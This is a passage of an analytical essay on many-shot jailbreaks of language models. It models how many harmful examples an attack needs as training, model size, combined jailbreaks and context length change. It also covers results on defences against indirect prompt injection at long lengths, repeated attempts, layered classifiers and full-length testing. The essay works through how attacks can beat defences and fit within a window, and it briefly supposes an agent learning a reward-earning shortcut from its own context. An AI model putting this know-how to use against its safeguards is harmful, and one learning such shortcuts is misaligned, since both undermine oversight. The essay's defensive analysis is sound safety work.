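| α | Shots needed after C rises by 10% | Growth in C that offsets a window 10 times as long | Growth in C that offsets a window 250 times as long |
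|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 times as many | 1.12 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 2.6 times as many | 1.26 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.25 | 1.5 times as many | 1.78 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times as many | 3.16 times | 15.8 times |

The last column matches the growth from about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to a million today.

Flattening the slope α usually achieves more than raising the line. Halving α while C/L stays the same squares the number of shots needed, so an attack that took 256 shots would take 65,536. A floor K also helps when it is below the danger level L. With C at 100, α at 0.5 and L at 12.5, the attack needs 64 shots if K is 0, 178 if K is 5, 1,600 if K is 10 and 40,000 if K is 12.

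Anil and colleagues' plots for Claude 2.0 give a rough idea of realistic exponents. For harmful requests, the NLL fell from about 560 at 1 shot to about 400 at 64 shots. A single curve through those two points would have an α of about 0.08 with no floor, or about 0.23 with a floor of 300. Training that raised the one-shot NLL by 56 would then multiply the number of shots needed by 3.2 in the first case and by 2.3 in the second. A developer who has measured only those two points can't tell which figure applies.

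An error in L has as large an effect as a change in C, which is why the 2025 projection for Llama was so uncertain.

### How many shots fit in a window

The longest attacks on Claude 2.0 had 205 shots and took up nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per shot. The shots in the 2025 Llama experiment were shorter, at about 125 tokens. The number that fits therefore depends on the attacker's examples as well as on the window:

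| Tokens available | Shots of 340 tokens | Shots of 125 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 12 | 32 |
| 200,000 | 590 | 1,600 |
| 500,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 8,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 29,000 | 80,000 |

In early 2023, context windows were small enough to limit many-shot jailbreaks. A window could hold only twelve of the longer shots, which was too few to succeed often against Claude 2.0.

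Examples can take up almost all, but not all, of today's million-token windows. OpenAI caps GPT-6 Astra's input at 922,000 tokens, enough for about 2,700 of the longer shots. In Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the prompt, reasoning and answer share a window of about a million tokens, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

The largest context windows have grown less since 2024 than in the year before. Some models already accepted a million tokens in April 2024, and Anil and colleagues cite Google research with 10 million. If a million remains the standard, developers can plan for that length. But the Google research suggests that a tenfold increase is technically possible, and a defence that barely works at a million tokens would fail at 10 million unless α were very small.

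### The choice of curve can reverse the verdict

The calculation so far assumes a power law, under which training multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs. In the Bayesian account, training adds a fixed number of shots instead.

Suppose a harmful behaviour starts at odds of one in a million, 200 shots are enough to elicit it, and training then cuts the starting odds to one in a trillion. Under a power law with an α of 0.25 and no floor, the attack now needs 3,200 shots. At 340 tokens each, that is slightly more than a million-token window can hold. Under the Bayesian law, the attack needs 400 shots, which would take up about a seventh of the window.

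The two laws differ even more on how much training would offset a longer context window. For the same attack to need 2,900 shots instead of 200, the starting odds would have to be about one in 500 billion under the power law and one in 10^87 under the Bayesian law. No one could confirm the Bayesian figure by sampling answers, and training that achieved it would have to do far more than make the behaviour rare.

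Arora and colleagues found that both laws fit existing measurements about equally well, so a developer should assume the less favourable one until someone has tested the model with prompts that nearly fill its context window.

### Larger models and combined attacks

The constants also vary between models. The larger Claude 2.0 models often had a higher exponent, α. If an attack needs 3,000 shots when α is 0.25, it needs only about 800 when α is 0.3 and C and L are the same.

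Size doesn't always act through the slope. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fitted an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, using a formula that includes both the number of shots, n, and the number of parameters, N:

NLL = Cₙ(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term falls as the prompt gets longer. The second term, which replaces the floor, falls as the model gets larger, so a larger model has a lower floor but learns at the same speed. This formula fit the results well on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but not on questions that probe for psychopathy. On a harmful task, either a steeper slope or a lower floor would help the attacker. A developer therefore can't carry the constants over from a small model to a large one, even if both have had the same safety training.

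Attackers can also reduce C by combining attacks, as Anil and colleagues did with a stock phrase. Team members who repeated the work on HarmBench also found that combinations helped. The team first optimised strings of tokens on prompts without examples, and these strings worked less well in long prompts. When the team optimised a string on prompts that already contained ten examples, the string's effect no longer depended strongly on the number of shots, in tests of up to 30. An attacker who tailors the combination may therefore do better than the original results suggest.

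The table below shows how these changes could add up in a hypothetical model with an α of 0.1 and no floor. Only the first row uses the length of a real attack, the longest one on Claude 2.0.

| Change | Shots needed | Tokens at 340 per shot |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 205 | 70,000 |
| Training raises C by 50% | 11,800 | 4 million |
| A second jailbreak lowers C by 10% | 4,100 | 1.4 million |
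| A larger model has an α of 0.12 | 1,000 | 350,000 |

After training, the attack is four times as long as a million-token window. Adding the second jailbreak still doesn't make it fit, though with 125-token examples it would need only about 515,000 tokens. With the larger model, it fits easily in either case. Two modest changes can therefore undo a fairly large gain from training, even without a longer window.

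### Effects of length itself

A formula that depends only on the number of shots, n, leaves out prompt length, which was the main factor in tests by Kim and colleagues. Success rates often rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew, so a smooth curve fitted to the middle of the range of lengths would miss the final rise.

Long prompts can also weaken a model's refusals even when they contain no harmful examples. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that long, harmless text made most of the models they tested more likely to answer harmful requests. They also found that lengthening a prompt could help an attacker more than making extra attempts with the same computing budget.

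If long context by itself weakens refusals, a larger window can make a model less safe even when adding more examples to a many-shot attack doesn't make it more successful. Training only on many-shot attacks might not fix that, because the model would also need to keep refusing harmful requests after long stretches of ordinary text.

Defences can also weaken as inputs get longer. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested several defences against a different attack, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads for someone else. The study used 694 questions with short source texts and expanded each text to about 4,000 words, so that the two versions differed mainly in length.

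With a reminder not to follow instructions in the document, 43% of the attacks succeeded with the short texts and 81% with the long ones. With a warning about malicious content, the rate rose from 51% to 80%. On Llama-3.1-70B, apparently the model behind these figures, 76% of the attacks with long texts succeeded without any defence, so both measures had become useless at that length.

Repeating the user's instruction after the document held up better as texts got longer. Attacks on the same Llama model succeeded 29% of the time with short texts and 25% with long ones. This fits the finding on many-shot attacks that a refusal works far better at the end of the prompt than at the start. But the advantage shrank against an attack the team designed to get past its own filter, which keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. With the repeated instruction, that attack succeeded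 16% of the time with short texts and 40% with long ones. With the filter, its success rate rose from 5% to 23%.

Four thousand words is a small fraction of a modern context window, and hiding one instruction in a long text is nearly the opposite of filling the text with examples, so the experiment can't predict how well a many-shot defence will work at a million tokens. It is still a reason to test defences at the context lengths people will use, particularly against attackers who know how the defences work.

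### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still leave a high risk if the attacker keeps trying. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
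| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The 2% row corresponds to the best result in the 2024 paper, which came from placing warnings around the prompt. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that success rate would probably get an answer.

The attempts may not be independent, however. The 2% means that the model answered about five of 256 different questions, which doesn't show what would happen if someone asked the same question 100 times. If the model always answered those five and never answered the others, asking again wouldn't help. If half the questions had a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but 100 attempts would succeed on 49% of the questions instead of 87%. Greedy decoding is an extreme case, because the model then normally gives the same answer to the same prompt.

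Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. Someone who changes the examples after each failure can learn what works, so later attempts may have better odds. But a developer that notices a run of long, similar prompts can block the account before the hundredth attempt. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

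Price is a weaker barrier. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so 100 prompts of a million tokens would cost about $800. Rereading text that the system has already processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens. If the attempts shared nearly all their text, the total could fall below $30, not counting the answers or any charge for storage. The length of a prompt therefore doesn't make repetition expensive, though these prices aren't evidence that such an attack would work on Fable.

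Developers also need to run more tests when attackers can try repeatedly. If none of 256 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. To show that this chance is no more than about 5%, a developer would need to show that the success rate per attempt is 0.05% or lower, which takes around 6,000 tests with no successful attacks.

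### Shorter windows

Limiting the context window is the most direct response, and it has a precedent in Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Anil and colleagues mention that its behaviour drifted in long conversations until Microsoft restricted their length. Developers already set different limits for different models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for several recent models in its chat product, 500,000 for some older ones, including Fable 5, and 200,000 for the rest.

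A shorter context window would not protect a model that has no other defence. Even a 200,000-token window holds about 590 examples of 340 tokens each, almost three times as many as the longest attacks on Claude 2.0 used. The limit is more useful in combination with training. If training has raised the number of examples needed to 1,000, an attack with 340-token examples does not fit in a 200,000-token window, but it does fit in a million-token window. The attacker could get around the smaller limit with 125-token examples, if those worked equally well.

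Shortening the context window would make models less useful to all users, though very few of them are attackers. Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, presents learning from examples in the prompt as one of the main benefits of a long window, and attributes much of what limited earlier models in practice to short windows. Anil and colleagues reject shortening the window because of this loss to users. As a compromise, developers could offer the full window only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked, but honest users without that access would still be worse off.

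### Layered defences

A second defence can reduce the attack success rate more than further training on the same attack can. If 2% of attacks get past the model's training and a classifier misses 5% of those, 0.1% succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, the classifier lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 87% to about 10%.

That multiplication is valid only if the two defences fail independently. Attackers will look for prompts that beat both, and the prompts that mislead the model may also be the hardest for a classifier to judge. The 5% should therefore be the classifier's miss rate on attacks that have already beaten the model, not its average across all attacks.

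Another kind of layer makes a successful attack less harmful rather than less likely. With Fable 5.2, as with Fable 5, Anthropic routes many flagged queries to less capable models. A harmful answer from one of these models is likely to be less useful to the attacker than one from Fable. People whose harmless questions trigger the safeguards also get an answer, which makes a cautious threshold for flagging easier to tolerate.

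### Testing and reporting at full length

The model that is safest on short prompts may not be the safest choice for long documents. In Lu and colleagues' long-document tests, Qwen2.5-7B was the safest of the eight open-weight models when given only the instruction, with a safety rate of 77%. With the documents included, its rate was 19%, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which had scored lower on the instruction alone, came first with 31%. These models are now old, and the stricter scoring of the long version lowers every model's rate.

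Full-length tests are affordable for a developer. At Fable 5.2's list price, 256 prompts of a million tokens would cost about $2,000 in input, though the 6,000 tests needed to establish a very low rate would cost about $48,000. Comparisons between prompt lengths also need the same final questions at every length, because some of the apparent effect of length could otherwise come from differences in question difficulty. Anil and colleagues kept the questions the same by building their longest prompts first and then removing examples from the beginning.

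A success rate by itself doesn't show how close a model is to failing. Suppose two models both have an NLL of 20 at 200 shots, a danger level of 12.5 and no floor. Neither gives a harmful answer in the test, so both have a success rate of zero. If the first model's α is 0.5, it reaches the danger level at 512 shots, well inside a 200,000-token window. If the second model's α is 0.1, it reaches that level at about 22,000 shots, which would take more than 7 million tokens. Reporting the slope and the floor would reveal this difference.

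The slope and floor are useful only if the report also gives the danger level, the range of lengths used in the fit and the uncertainty in each constant. Without these, a reader can't calculate how many shots an attack would need to reach the danger level or tell how far that calculation goes beyond the data.

### Whether partial protection is enough

The argument for accepting partial protection starts with the fact, which Anil and colleagues concede, that no attacker has an unlimited prompt. Leading models' context windows have stayed near a million tokens, and when the slope is shallow, a small rise in the intercept can make the attack need a longer prompt than the window allows. An imperfect defence can also change what attackers do. Once a many-shot jailbreak takes more effort than other ways of getting the same answer, strengthening the defence further protects few people, and the developer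 may do better to defend against the easier attacks.

However, the protection depends on a context window limit that the developer has commercial reasons to raise. Anil and colleagues call their discovery a cautionary tale because a longer window had seemed a harmless product update. A team could make the same mistake again if it extends the window without knowing that an earlier safety assessment relied on the old limit.

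Counting the shots an attacker needs also misses cases with no attacker. Anil and colleagues worry that an AI agent on a long task could learn bad behaviour from its own accumulated context, for example by learning that a shortcut earns a reward. Ordinary work can fill the agent's context window, so making long prompts inconvenient to write offers no protection. A flatter slope might offer some, if it also applied to this kind of learning.

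The weight these objections deserve depends on the harm at stake. For insults or mild misinformation, a 2% success rate at full context length may be tolerable, because most users will never try the attack and one success does little damage. For help with a biological weapon, a single answer could matter, and attackers may try hundreds of times. Raising the intercept is then not enough by itself, even if the power law predicts that the attack needs a prompt longer than the context window. The developer would also need measurements showing a flat slope or a high floor up to the longest prompt the model accepts, and a separate defence for attacks that still get through.
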